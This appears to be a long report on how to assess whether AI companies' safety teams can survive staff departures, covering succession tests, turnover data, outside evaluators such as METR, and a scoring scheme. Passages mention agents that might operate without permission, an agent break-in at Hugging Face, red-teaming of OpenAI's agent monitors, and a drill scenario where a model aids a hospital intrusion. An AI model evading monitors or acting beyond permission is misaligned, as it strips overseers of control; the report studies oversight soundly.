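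#### A newcomer repeats an old evaluation

The company picks an evaluation from its last major release and gives the written record to someone who has the right general skills but has never worked on that test. She gets the saved version of the model and the same computing budget and time as the original team. She doesn't know the result and may not talk to anyone who ran the test. Livermore chose its three physicists because they were ignorant of weapons. Similarly, the newcomer should come from a different team, because A's immediate colleagues may have picked up A's habits without noticing.

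An outside tester could also repeat an evaluation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given an outside evaluator more than two weeks of continuous access before a release, which is probably enough time to repeat one.

The newcomer passes if she reaches the same conclusion as the original team and chance could explain any difference in the score. Suppose the original team found that the model completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the company's danger threshold is 50. If the two runs are independent, chance will seldom produce a gap of more than about 14 tasks. A newcomer who measures 55 therefore passes, while one who measures 35 fails. Scoring too low is the worse error, because she would report that the model is below the threshold. It is also the more likely error, since a model with poor instructions or broken tools usually completes fewer tasks. A score of 48 is harder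 to judge because the gap is small but reverses the conclusion, so the record should include instructions for handling results this close to the threshold.

Even a newcomer who passes should hand in a list of the questions she couldn't answer from the record. If the company adds the answers, the next person's work will be easier. In a harder version of the test, the newcomer then evaluates a new model with no earlier results, and a second evaluator checks her work.

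#### A deputy runs a release review

For this test, A is away and nobody may contact her. Her deputy receives the test results for a real release, decides what further evidence she needs, and writes the recommendation. After A returns, she writes her own recommendation without seeing the deputy's.

The deputy and A don't have to agree. If the deputy recommends a delay for a good reason that A missed, she has done better than if she had guessed what A would say. The assessor can make the test harder by removing one required evaluation from the file beforehand. The deputy then passes only if she notices the gap and refuses to sign until somebody fills it, even if that delays the launch.

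The product team's behavior matters just as much. If its managers ignore the deputy's questions, or wait for A to come back before they take the delay seriously, the authority still belongs to A. A rehearsal based on an old release can't reveal this, because no money depends on the outcome. The company should therefore use a live release, perhaps a minor one at first.

#### An incident drill without the usual leader

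The drill should start at a bad time, such as a Sunday night, without warning staff in advance. In the scenario, a monitor reports that a deployed model is helping someone break into a hospital's computers. The person who normally leads the response may watch but not speak.

The assessor records how long it takes for someone to take charge, for that person to decide what to do, and for the engineers to restrict the model or restore an earlier version. The engineers should carry out these steps on a test system, because only describing a rollback won't reveal problems such as an expired password. The team passes if someone takes charge under the written plan and finishes within the time the plan allows. It fails if everyone waits for the leader, if two people give conflicting orders, or if only the leader knows a necessary password or phone number.

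#### A successor explains a change to the framework

Every change to the safety framework should come with a reason that someone who wasn't involved in the decision can follow. To test this, the assessor gives a successor two versions of the framework and the notes on what changed, then asks her about a case the text doesn't settle.

Suppose the company dropped a biology test last year. If it did so because every new model got full marks, the successor should look for a harder test. If the test took too long, she might bring it back now that computing is cheaper. If it gave misleading results, she should leave it out. She passes if she can work out from the notes why the company dropped the test and what would justify bringing it back. If the notes record only that the company "streamlined" its evaluations, she can't do this, and she may repeat the mistake the change was meant to correct.

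### What companies told the 2026 Index

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice and which parts of an emergency response they had in place. The table below gives the answers of the five companies that took part.

| Company | Framework | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Describes rollback, response plans and on-call staff; doesn't mention a live drill |
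| Anthropic | Published, substantially implemented | Refers to its policies and website |
| Google DeepMind | Published, fully implemented | No published answer |
| Meta | Published, substantially implemented | No published answer |
| Z.ai | No published framework | Says it has all five listed elements, including a live drill in the past year |

These answers are hard to compare. OpenAI chose the lowest category open to a company with a published framework, which may mean that it has done less than the others or judged itself more strictly. Anthropic and Meta chose a category that asked them to name what was unfinished, but neither published answer does. Google DeepMind said it had implemented everything required by its policy "and the risks we have detected," so it could still lack safeguards for risks it hasn't detected.

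Only Z.ai reported a full live drill. It also said that within the past twelve months it had successfully tested a full rollback and rapid restrictions on what its models can do. Z.ai's overall grade was D-, so either the Index misses a real strength or the company overstated its testing. Records of the drill would help show which is true.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made the model too flattering. This is better evidence than a survey answer because it showed that the company could restore an earlier version when it needed to. An assessor would still want to know who led the response and whether anyone else could have. The survey covers whether a company has named an incident commander, but not whether the response works when that person is unavailable.

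### When models change faster than the procedures

These tests could reward companies for doing last year's work well, since a newcomer can perfectly repeat an evaluation that no longer measures anything. Paulk and colleagues recognized the problem in software, where a radical change of technology can make a team perform worse than its organization's usual standard. In AI safety, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some of its older evaluations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm had reached saturation, meaning that they could no longer reveal much about newer models. It replaced fixed dialogues with simulated users who respond to what the model writes.

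The objection is right about the content of tests, but much of the procedure around them can stay the same for years. A company should fix in advance:

- that it tests every major model before release, and again if it changes the model afterwards
- what result would count as dangerous, written down before anyone sees the scores
- what the testers must record, including failed runs and departures from the plan
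- that a second person checks the conclusion
- what happens if the result is unclear, with delay as the default

Evaluators should use their own judgement to decide which tasks to use, how to get the best performance out of a model, what an odd result means, and when a test has become too easy. They should be free to abandon a standard test halfway through if they think it is measuring the wrong thing, as long as they write down why and replace it.

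The company can't write that judgement into a manual, but it can arrange for more than one person to acquire it. The weapons laboratories did this by pairing new designers with experienced ones. An AI company could require two people to develop every new evaluation together, with the junior one leading the next. This takes time when staff have the least to spare, so some managers will want to skip it. If they do, only one person will understand the newest test, which is often the most important.

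### Whether AI agents reduce the dependence or hide it

AI agents now do some of the safety work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI monitor reviews its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may violate a user's intentions or company rules. OpenAI also listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects.

Using an agent makes a company less dependent on individuals in some ways. An agent doesn't resign, and its instructions and logs stay on the company's computers. A also has to explain things to an agent that she wouldn't have written down for B, so some of her tacit knowledge may end up in the instructions. The company could use an agent as the newcomer in the first test and repeat an old evaluation every week at little cost. If the agent failed, the company would learn that the record has gaps. A success would be less informative,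 because the agent may have filled those gaps with lucky guesses, and no person would have learned to do the evaluation.

Agents can also make the company more dependent on A. If A and twenty agents can do what used to take five people, the company may not hire the other four. The tests still run on time and the reports look complete, but A may be the only person who can tell when an agent has made a mistake, and no one else needs to learn how while she is there.

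The company can test successors by planting errors. For example, it could alter the log of an evaluation that an agent ran so that a dozen tool crashes count as failures by the model, then have A's potential successors, B and C, independently review the log and the agent's conclusion. Each passes by finding the error and explaining how it affects the result. If both approve the conclusion and only A would have caught the error, the task has a coverage of one person, no matter how many agents work on it.

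The company should also repeat the test with a new set of planted errors each time it upgrades the model behind its agents, before it relies on the new agents to help decide on a release. An upgrade replaces all the agents on the same day, which doesn't happen to human teams. The new agents may be better at nearly everything and still make mistakes that B has never seen.

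## What an organization loses when people leave

The tests above show whether B could replace A. An assessor also needs to know how often people like A leave and how much an organization usually loses when they do. Companies have most of the data on departures in their personnel records. The assessor has to estimate the loss mainly from research into other organizations, from restaurants to biology laboratories.

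### How to measure turnover

A single turnover rate for the whole company says very little about its safety staff. An assessor should ask for six figures:

- The yearly rate is the number of people who left in twelve months, divided by the average number employed. For a safety team, this should include people who moved to other departments, because the team loses a tester who joins a product group just as surely as one who resigns.
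- For the rate among senior safety staff, the company lists everyone who leads a safety task or holds a decision right, and counts how many gave up that role during the year.
- Tenure should be the median time people have spent on their present task, since someone with six years at the company may have run its biology tests for only two months.
- The time a post stands empty runs until a successor has the same powers. If an acting head of safety can't block a release as her predecessor could, the post is still empty.
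- The share of posts filled from within shows whether the company has been training successors, although each promotion opens another vacancy one level down.
- The same figures for other technical departments show whether people are leaving the company in general or its safety work in particular.

The following example is invented. Each rate is the number who left divided by the average of the two headcounts.

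| Group | Staff on 1 January | Staff on 31 December | Left during the year | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 1,000 | 1,400 | 96 | 8% |
| All safety staff | 50 | 70 | 6 | 10% |
| Senior safety staff | 6 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Senior staff in other departments | 120 | 140 | 13 | 10% |

Four of the six people who led the company's safety work in January were gone by December. The company could still truthfully report that turnover was 8% and that its safety department grew by 40%. It replaced all four, so even a count of senior safety staff wouldn't have shown the loss.

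With only six people, the departure rate varies widely by chance. If each of them had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the same as for senior staff elsewhere in the company, at least one would leave in almost half of all years. A single departure, which makes the rate 17%, is therefore no sign of trouble. Four departures in one year would happen by chance about once in 800 years.

That calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues often don't. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies of turnover in groups and organizations and found that turnover correlated with other changes in personnel, such as transfers and dismissals, at 0.35 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Hancock and colleagues attribute this to contagion, in which people start looking for other jobs after they see colleagues find better ones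 or have to take over the work of those who left. A bad manager could produce the same pattern by driving each person out separately. Either way, an assessor who sees two senior people leave should expect a higher risk of a third departure.

### Retention at AI companies

No public source gives a turnover rate for the safety staff of any leading AI company. The latest figures on technical staff come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where researchers and engineers work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the firm's count of how many people each company hired for every one who left.

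| Company | Hires per departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. A sharp fall in this ratio doesn't necessarily mean that more people are leaving, because the ratio depends as much on hiring. If a company loses 100 people a year, its ratio is 12 if it hires 1,200 and 2 if it hires 200. Part of Anthropic's high ratio must likewise come from its growth, since Zeki estimates that its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year.

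Zeki compiled its data in August 2026 from public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, and may have missed some staff. The data cover research scientists and engineers but not managers or executives, so they might not show the departure of a head of safety. They also would not show that Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu that month.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated the share of new employees who were still at each company after two years. Anthropic kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If people left at a constant rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%.

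SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people may be slow to update after leaving a job. The Meta figure covers the whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was then a small company, so its retention of those hires may not predict how many of its much larger staff will stay.

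#### Following a named team

Zeki also tracked the 29 people who wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 have left the company. That is about 11% a year over five years, almost the same pace as SignalFire's figure for new recruits at Google DeepMind, though Nolan describes it as heavy losses. A team can lose nearly half its members in five years without an unusual number leaving in any one year.

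Even the 16 who stayed may no longer work on proteins. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's original authors during the previous year, some of them to projects related to its Gemini models. A company's retention rate counts reassigned employees as retained, so a safety team could lose most of its members to other projects without lowering the rate.

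An outsider can copy Zeki's approach for safety work by looking up where everyone credited with the safety tests in a two-year-old system card works now, then doing the same for everyone named on a paper from another department. The result would at least cover the right group of people, though it would miss anyone the card doesn't name, and people who have changed jobs inside the company may look as if they still do safety work.

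### Whether high turnover goes with poor performance

Three reviews published in 2013 each combined dozens of earlier studies of how employee turnover relates to an organization's performance. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw) found a correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance across 110 samples. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues) found a correlation of only −0.03 across 48. *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover* (Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht) drew on 82 studies and found that turnover was more closely related to immediate results, such as how well staff serve customers, than to distant ones such as profit.

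The 2016 review by Hancock and colleagues combined the three earlier reviews and added newer work. Only 29 studies had appeared in all three, and more than 90 papers had appeared in just one. This small overlap probably explains much of the disagreement.

Correlations this small are hard to picture, so the last column of the table below shows what percentage of low-turnover organizations would perform better than the median, assuming that turnover and performance both follow a bell curve. If turnover made no difference, it would be 50%.

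| Review | What it compared with turnover | Correlation | Low-turnover organizations that beat the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Shaw | Overall performance | −0.15 | 55% |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2013 | Overall performance | −0.03 | 51% |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2013 | Quality and safety | −0.12 | 54% |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2016 | Overall performance | −0.04 | 51% |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2016 | Overall performance, turnover among managers only | −0.14 | 54% |
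| Hancock and colleagues, 2016 | Service quality | −0.22 | 57% |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2016 | Innovation | −0.23 | 57% |

An organization's overall turnover rate barely predicts its performance. The relationship is stronger when the people leaving are managers or when the outcome measured is innovation. Both matter for a safety team, where a few senior people often design the new tests. But even the correlation with innovation, −0.23, leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained.

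It also matters who leaves and why. Park and Shaw found a correlation of −0.15 for people who chose to leave and almost none for people the company dismissed. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987), which combined 24 studies of 7,717 people, found that good performers are less likely to leave than poor ones in most organizations, with a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving. The typical person who leaves may therefore be easier to spare than the typical person who stays. An AI company can't count on that, because its competitors are trying to hire its best researchers.

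Researchers also disagree about whether some turnover is healthy. Park and Shaw concluded that "lower turnover is always better," as quoted by the British Psychological Society. Hancock and colleagues think the relationship may look like an upside-down U, so that a little turnover helps and a lot does harm, but their evidence is weak. The curve they measured is extremely slight, with a coefficient of 0.004, and a positive coefficient normally means that the harm levels off as turnover rises, which doesn't fit an upside-down U.

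In CFO magazine, the management researcher John Boudreau questioned the habit of treating every avoided departure as a saving of one and a half times the person's salary. He advised leaders to concentrate on the turnover that matters most to results. At an AI company, that means the departure of anyone who is the only name in a row of the coverage table.

### Evidence from deaths and hospital stays

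These correlations can't show that departures cause poor performance. People also leave organizations that are already failing, and a bad chief executive can cause both the departures and the poor results. Some economists avoid this problem by studying people who died suddenly or fell ill, because these events have little to do with how well the organization was doing.

#### Star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career. They compared these collaborators with similar researchers who had worked with eminent scientists who lived. After an eminent scientist died, the collaborators published 5% to 8% fewer papers, adjusted for quality, and their output didn't recover.

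The 5% to 8% figure covers only what the colleagues lost. It excludes the star's own papers, which also stopped. If evaluator A leaves, her company similarly loses her work and whatever B and C could do only with her help.

The decline depended more on whether a collaborator worked on similar ideas than on whether she worked nearby. To find out whom A's departure will affect, an assessor should therefore start with the people working on the same problem, even if they are in another building or organization.

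#### Founders

The losses were far larger when the person who died had founded the company. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, 2013) studied more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs who died while their companies were young, and compared those companies with similar ones whose founders survived. On average, the founder's death reduced sales by about 60% and employment by about 17%. The effect was stronger for founders with more education and skill, and it was still large in companies that had begun to mature.

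Most of these companies were very small, and the founder was often the owner, manager and main salesperson. An AI company with thousands of employees would be very unlikely to lose 60% of its sales if one founder died.

#### Chief executives

*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, uses Danish hospital records to compare companies' performance while the chief executive was in hospital with their performance under the same person at other times. Profitability and investment both fell significantly while the chief executive was away. Because the comparison is between periods under the same chief executive, the result can't be explained by weak companies attracting weak leaders. The researchers found no similar effect when other senior executives went into hospital.

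The study measured profit, which is the wrong outcome for judging whether a company can easily do without its head of safety for a while. If nobody questions a launch while she is away, the product goes out sooner and profit may rise. The damage would appear later, if at all, when users find a danger that she would have caught.

### When one person matters most

Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in growing companies and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff. The leading AI companies fit both descriptions, and several still have a founder as chief executive. An assessor therefore has good reason to treat a founder's departure as more serious than that of a hired executive with the same title. The evidence is weaker on whether a company's age matters in itself, because Becker and Hvide studied only young companies.

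How easily the company can find a replacement also matters. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, 2022) examined about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. After a death, the employer on average raised the pay of the remaining staff and was more likely to keep them. Where few people outside the company did the same kind of work, pay rose more and the employer hired fewer outsiders, which suggests that it had to rely on the staff it already had.

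Few people have tested a frontier model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and most of them already work for a competitor, a government institute or a specialist nonprofit. If A leaves, the company will probably depend on B and C for months, however much it offers to pay a recruit. Clear procedures may reduce the harm, as Ton and Huckman found in shops, but mainly when the work repeats known tasks.

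### When a departure makes room for others

A departure can also do some good. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar fields whose stars were still alive. As in Azoulay's earlier work, the stars' collaborators published less in the field after the death. But scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

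The researchers concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure while she was alive. The same could happen in a safety team whose famous leader designed all the main tests. Her colleagues may think for years that one of the tests measures the wrong thing but say so only after she leaves.

That benefit depends on newcomers being able to enter. Any biologist with funding can start working on a dead colleague's subject, just as strangers could rescue some of the abandoned open-source projects described earlier. But a newcomer can join an AI company's evaluation team only if the company hires them and gives them access to its models. If the company leaves the post empty to save money, the departure makes no room for anyone.

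Renewal is also slow. The new papers appeared over years, while an AI company may have to test its next model within weeks of a resignation. An assessor should therefore count the immediate loss in full. She can raise her estimate later if the successor has improved something, for example by replacing a test that the former leader had defended for too long.

### What this means for a safety team

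None of these studies measures safety capacity. The closest outcome is "quality and safety" (−0.12), but safety there means things like accidents at work, not the ability to find a dangerous skill in an AI model. The other outcomes are sales, profit, customer satisfaction and published papers.

An assessor can still use the research to decide where to look. Founders, people with few possible replacements, and the group that worked most closely with whoever left all deserve much more attention than the overall turnover rate. But she can't use the research to calculate the size of the loss. For example, a finding that a star scientist's collaborators published 8% less doesn't justify deducting 8% from a company's score.

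A scientist who dies suddenly, unlike one who resigns, can't hand over her work or answer questions later, so these studies may overstate how much knowledge a company loses when somebody resigns. But a person who resigns can join a competitor and take colleagues with her. This summer two other AlphaFold researchers followed John Jumper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, as Nolan reported.

Averages can also mislead, because safety work often matters most in rare cases. A team that has become 5% worse at finding dangers may get through ten releases with no visible difference and then miss something serious in the eleventh. A company that relies on incidents to reveal what it lost will find out too late to prevent the first one.

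The company can instead measure the loss directly by comparing a team that lost someone with a team that didn't. Suppose the lead biology evaluator leaves in June. Before that, the biology tests took 10 working days per model and the cyber tests took 12. On the next model, the biology tests take 16 days and the cyber tests 14. The cyber team lost nobody, so its two extra days probably reflect a more complicated model, and about four of the six extra days in biology are probably due to the departure. The company should also compare the number of mistakes that a second evaluator finds in each team's work, because a team under pressure may finish on time by checking less. One model is a small sample, but unlike the Norwegian and Danish studies, this comparison measures the company's own safety work.

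## Grading the evidence and combining it into a score

An assessor needs to record how good her evidence is before she turns any of it into numbers. Suppose a company tells her that its safety team can delay a release and that employee B can replace employee A. She may have only an executive's word for the first claim, but have spent a week watching B do A's job. If she gives both claims the same credit, the company gains as much by making promises as by training people.

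### Four grades of evidence

An evidence grade shows how well the evidence supports a claim about a company. The table below gives an example of each grade for the claim that the safety team can delay a release.

| Grade | What the assessor has |
|---|---|
| Stated | The head of safety says in an interview that her team can delay any launch |
| Documented | A company rule now in force requires the team's written approval before a launch and lists who can overrule it |
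| Observed in use | Dated emails show that the team withheld its approval in March and that the launch moved by three weeks |
| Tested by an outsider | An outsider removes a required test result from the file for a real launch and sees the launch wait until somebody replaces it |

The assessor should keep the grade and the score in separate columns, because evidence of a weakness can also get a high grade. OpenAI's framework, for instance, is good documentary evidence that its Safety Advisory Group can't block a launch.

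It is better to calculate the score twice, once accepting every claim and once counting only what somebody has observed or tested. A wide gap between the results means that the company may be much weaker than it says. A single score could multiply each rating by a weight for its evidence, so that a stated claim earns perhaps a quarter of the credit of a tested one. But then a secretive company with an excellent team could get the same score as an open company with a poor one, and a reader couldn't tell which was which.

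Each piece of evidence also needs a date and the name of whoever held the post at the time. A launch delay in 2024 under a previous head of safety is weak evidence about her successor, even though it counts as observed in use. If a rule requires the team's approval but a launch went ahead without it, the assessor should give the launch more weight than the rule.

Documents are the easiest evidence to fake, because a company can write a policy the week before a rating closes. An assessor should be suspicious if the document is new, if it repeats the rater's criteria almost word for word, or if the people meant to follow it can't describe it. To check, the assessor can ask a tester, rather than the policy's author, what work they did under the policy last month.

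### What an outsider can learn without the company's help

Public documents usually show who has which formal powers and which tests the company reported. Job advertisements add a little about staffing. An advertisement for a lead biology evaluator means either that the last one left or that the team is growing. If it is still up six months later, the post is probably unfilled.

Comparing the author lists of two successive system cards helps to show who has gone, but not who can do the work now.

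Most of this evidence is stated or documented. Occasionally a public event shows a procedure in use, as when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. For most questions about who can do which task, an assessor with only public sources should write "unknown" instead of guessing.

### Asking the staff

Surveys and interviews can reveal things that no company publishes, such as who people ask when a test result makes no sense. They work badly when they ask for impressions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing, and coarse questions.

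A later example shows how far an impression can be from what an assessor wants to know. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work, and their average answer in October was about 12 times. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

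The question "Could your team manage without A?" has the same problem, since it measures how confident people feel. An assessor will learn more by asking B when she last ran the biology test from start to finish and whom she asked for help. The assessor should also choose the interviewees from a full staff list, because a company that chooses them can leave out everyone who disagrees with it.

In a team of eight, colleagues can easily guess who said what. The assessor should therefore publish counts, such as "two of the three named evaluators had run the test alone," and keep each person's answers private. Former employees can often speak more freely, but they know only how the company worked until they left.

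### Inside access: METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's work in 2026 shows what companies will let an outsider see. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside four companies could start operating without permission. In the summer, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) tested how OpenAI watches its own agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) looked into the Hugging Face break-in, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

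| Subject | Time and people | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One-month assessment window, February to March | Best internal models with their raw reasoning, and private information about their use and monitoring | Could redact private information or withdraw silently, but not veto the public report |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Two people for three weeks, July to August | Code, monitor settings, internal documents and about a dozen interviews | The 61-page main report is internal |
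| The Hugging Face break-in | Three people for six days | Work on OpenAI's premises | Could redact; METR marked the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Research speed at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks, August to October | Internal test scores, data on computing and staffing, and about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The exercise at OpenAI found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. None of the four set out to measure how much the work depended on particular people, but similar access would make that possible. Rein and Kaufman interviewed researchers and engineers from the monitoring, safety and security teams. With a few more questions, they could have filled in the monitoring row of a coverage table.

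Inside access can also change an assessor's conclusions. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. After reading the private version and other internal data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

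#### Who controls what the public learns

In the four-company pilot, any participant could leave without the public finding out. A company that expected a bad result could therefore have withdrawn, so the published findings may be more favorable than a full set would have been. METR disclosed that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

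METR could say whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings, but not what they covered. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a fair reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information.

An assessment of staffing should need fewer redactions, since a coverage table with letters in place of names would hardly help a competitor. The assessor should insist on the right to publish the scores and a list of the requests the company refused. She should also agree in advance that she will announce it if the company withdraws.

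Knowing that METR has "reviewed" a company is of little use without knowing the terms, which can differ a great deal even at one company in one month. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on one internal document. Under the older terms for that review, Anthropic could have vetoed all of it, though it redacted nothing.

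#### Whether the outsider is independent

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. He also thinks METR has too few people and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

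The social ties are a concern, but they haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. METR's May review found that the company's report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer. Amodei offered the access in an essay in September, and an earlier test of Anthropic's monitoring happened because one employee there initiated it. If either of them left, the next evaluator might not get access. An assessor should ask who can end an outsider's access, just as she asks who can overrule a veto. A fixed-term contract would be more secure than a chief executive's promise.

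The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. An assessor could publish the same information about her own ties to the company, along with any friendships she has there.

Outsiders may also not know how to check what companies claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Claims about staff are much easier to check. Whether B ran the biology test alone in March has a yes-or-no answer, even if experts disagree about how much the test proves.

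### A scorecard with ten indicators

The scorecard below brings together the previous sections' measures of the people who can do the work, their authority, their possible successors, and their resources. The scores are 1, 0.5 or 0, because finer distinctions would suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

| Indicator | Evidence to ask for | Scale | Sign of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** people able to do each task | Dated records of complete work | 1: two or more; 0.5: one; 0: none | Deputies who have never done the task alone |
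| **Coverage:** sharing of new tests | Dates when the first and second person ran each test | 1: second person by the next major model; 0.5: by the one after; 0: later | The second person signs the result but didn't run the test |
| **Decision rights:** power to stop a release | Current rules and records of release decisions | 1: release needs approval; 0.5: team must give advice; 0: no formal role | Staff give approval after the launch and backdate it |
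| **Decision rights:** costly refusals | Records from before each decision | 1: under two holders of the post; 0.5: under one; 0: overruled every time | Vetoes only on trivial matters |
| **Decision rights:** security of the post | Rules on appointment, pay and dismissal | 1: board must approve a dismissal; 0.5: board must hear reasons; 0: an executive decides alone | The board approves every request without discussion |
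| **Succession:** newcomer repeats an evaluation | The newcomer's record and list of questions | 1: same conclusion unaided; 0.5: after one hint; 0: fails | The newcomer already knew the result |
| **Succession:** deputy runs a release review | Files from a live release | 1: major release; 0.5: minor release; 0: rehearsal only | Managers wait for the usual leader to return |
| **Succession:** cover for empty posts | Dates and powers of each stand-in | 1: full powers at once; 0.5: before the next release; 0: release with nobody in post | An "acting" head who can't block anything |
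| **Resources:** time to finish the tests | Test plans and launch dates | 1: finished before each of the last three major releases; 0.5: before two; 0: fewer | The team shortens the plan just before a launch |
| **Resources:** control of staff and computing power | Budgets and records of transfers | 1: cuts need the board's consent; 0.5: fixed for the year; 0: product managers can take them | Computing power that the team owns on paper but can't use during a launch |

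An indicator can also be "unknown" or "untested," as when a safety office has never faced a launch that it wanted to stop.

Trivial vetoes are probably the easiest way to make a weak safety office look strong. If a company reports that its office stopped 12 releases last year, the assessor should ignore the number and ask how much the most expensive refusal cost the company. She should also find out who wanted that release, because a veto that nobody resisted doesn't test the office's authority.

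The ten scores shouldn't go into one average, because strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. The assessor can instead report the lowest score in each of the four areas. That will make most companies look bad, but it shows them what to fix.

### The average, the weakest task and the departure test

The first indicator produces a separate score for each task, so the assessor has to decide how to combine them. The invented company scores 1 on five of its six tasks and 0.5 on the release recommendation, which only A can make. The average is 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92, and the lowest task score is 0.5.

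A departure test recalculates the score with one or more named people removed. Without A, three tasks still have at least two people, two tasks have one, and the release recommendation has nobody. The average becomes 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and the weakest task scores 0.

This company has nobody who can advise against a dangerous release, yet its average score of 0.67 could pass for adequate. Its lowest score, which is 0, shows the gap. But the lowest score would also be 0 if all eight people had left, so it can't show how widespread the loss is. Reporting both the average and the lowest score, before and after the departure test, avoids both problems.

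The test takes only minutes to repeat for other people, as the next table shows.

| Who leaves | Average | Weakest task | Tasks with nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0 |
| F | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| B, D and E | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| A and F | 0.58 | 0 | 2 |

Losing A does as much damage on this measure as losing B, D and E together. B may be just as talented, but her colleagues can do both of her tasks. The assessor should test pairs as well as individuals, because people often leave together. Eight people make only 28 pairs, so the assessor can check them all in a spreadsheet.

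Giving a task half credit when only one person can do it is a convention, and another assessor might prefer 0.8. The average would then be 0.97 with A and 0.77 without her. The weakest task's score would still fall to 0 without her, which is one reason to trust that score more than the average.

#### Deputies in name only

Both figures will be too high if the company lists deputies who have never done the job. Suppose the assessor finds no record that F has ever run the monitoring alone or that H has ever updated the framework without A. If she removes their names from those tasks, the average falls from 0.92 to 0.75. Without A, it falls to 0.50, and the number of tasks with nobody listed rises from one to three.

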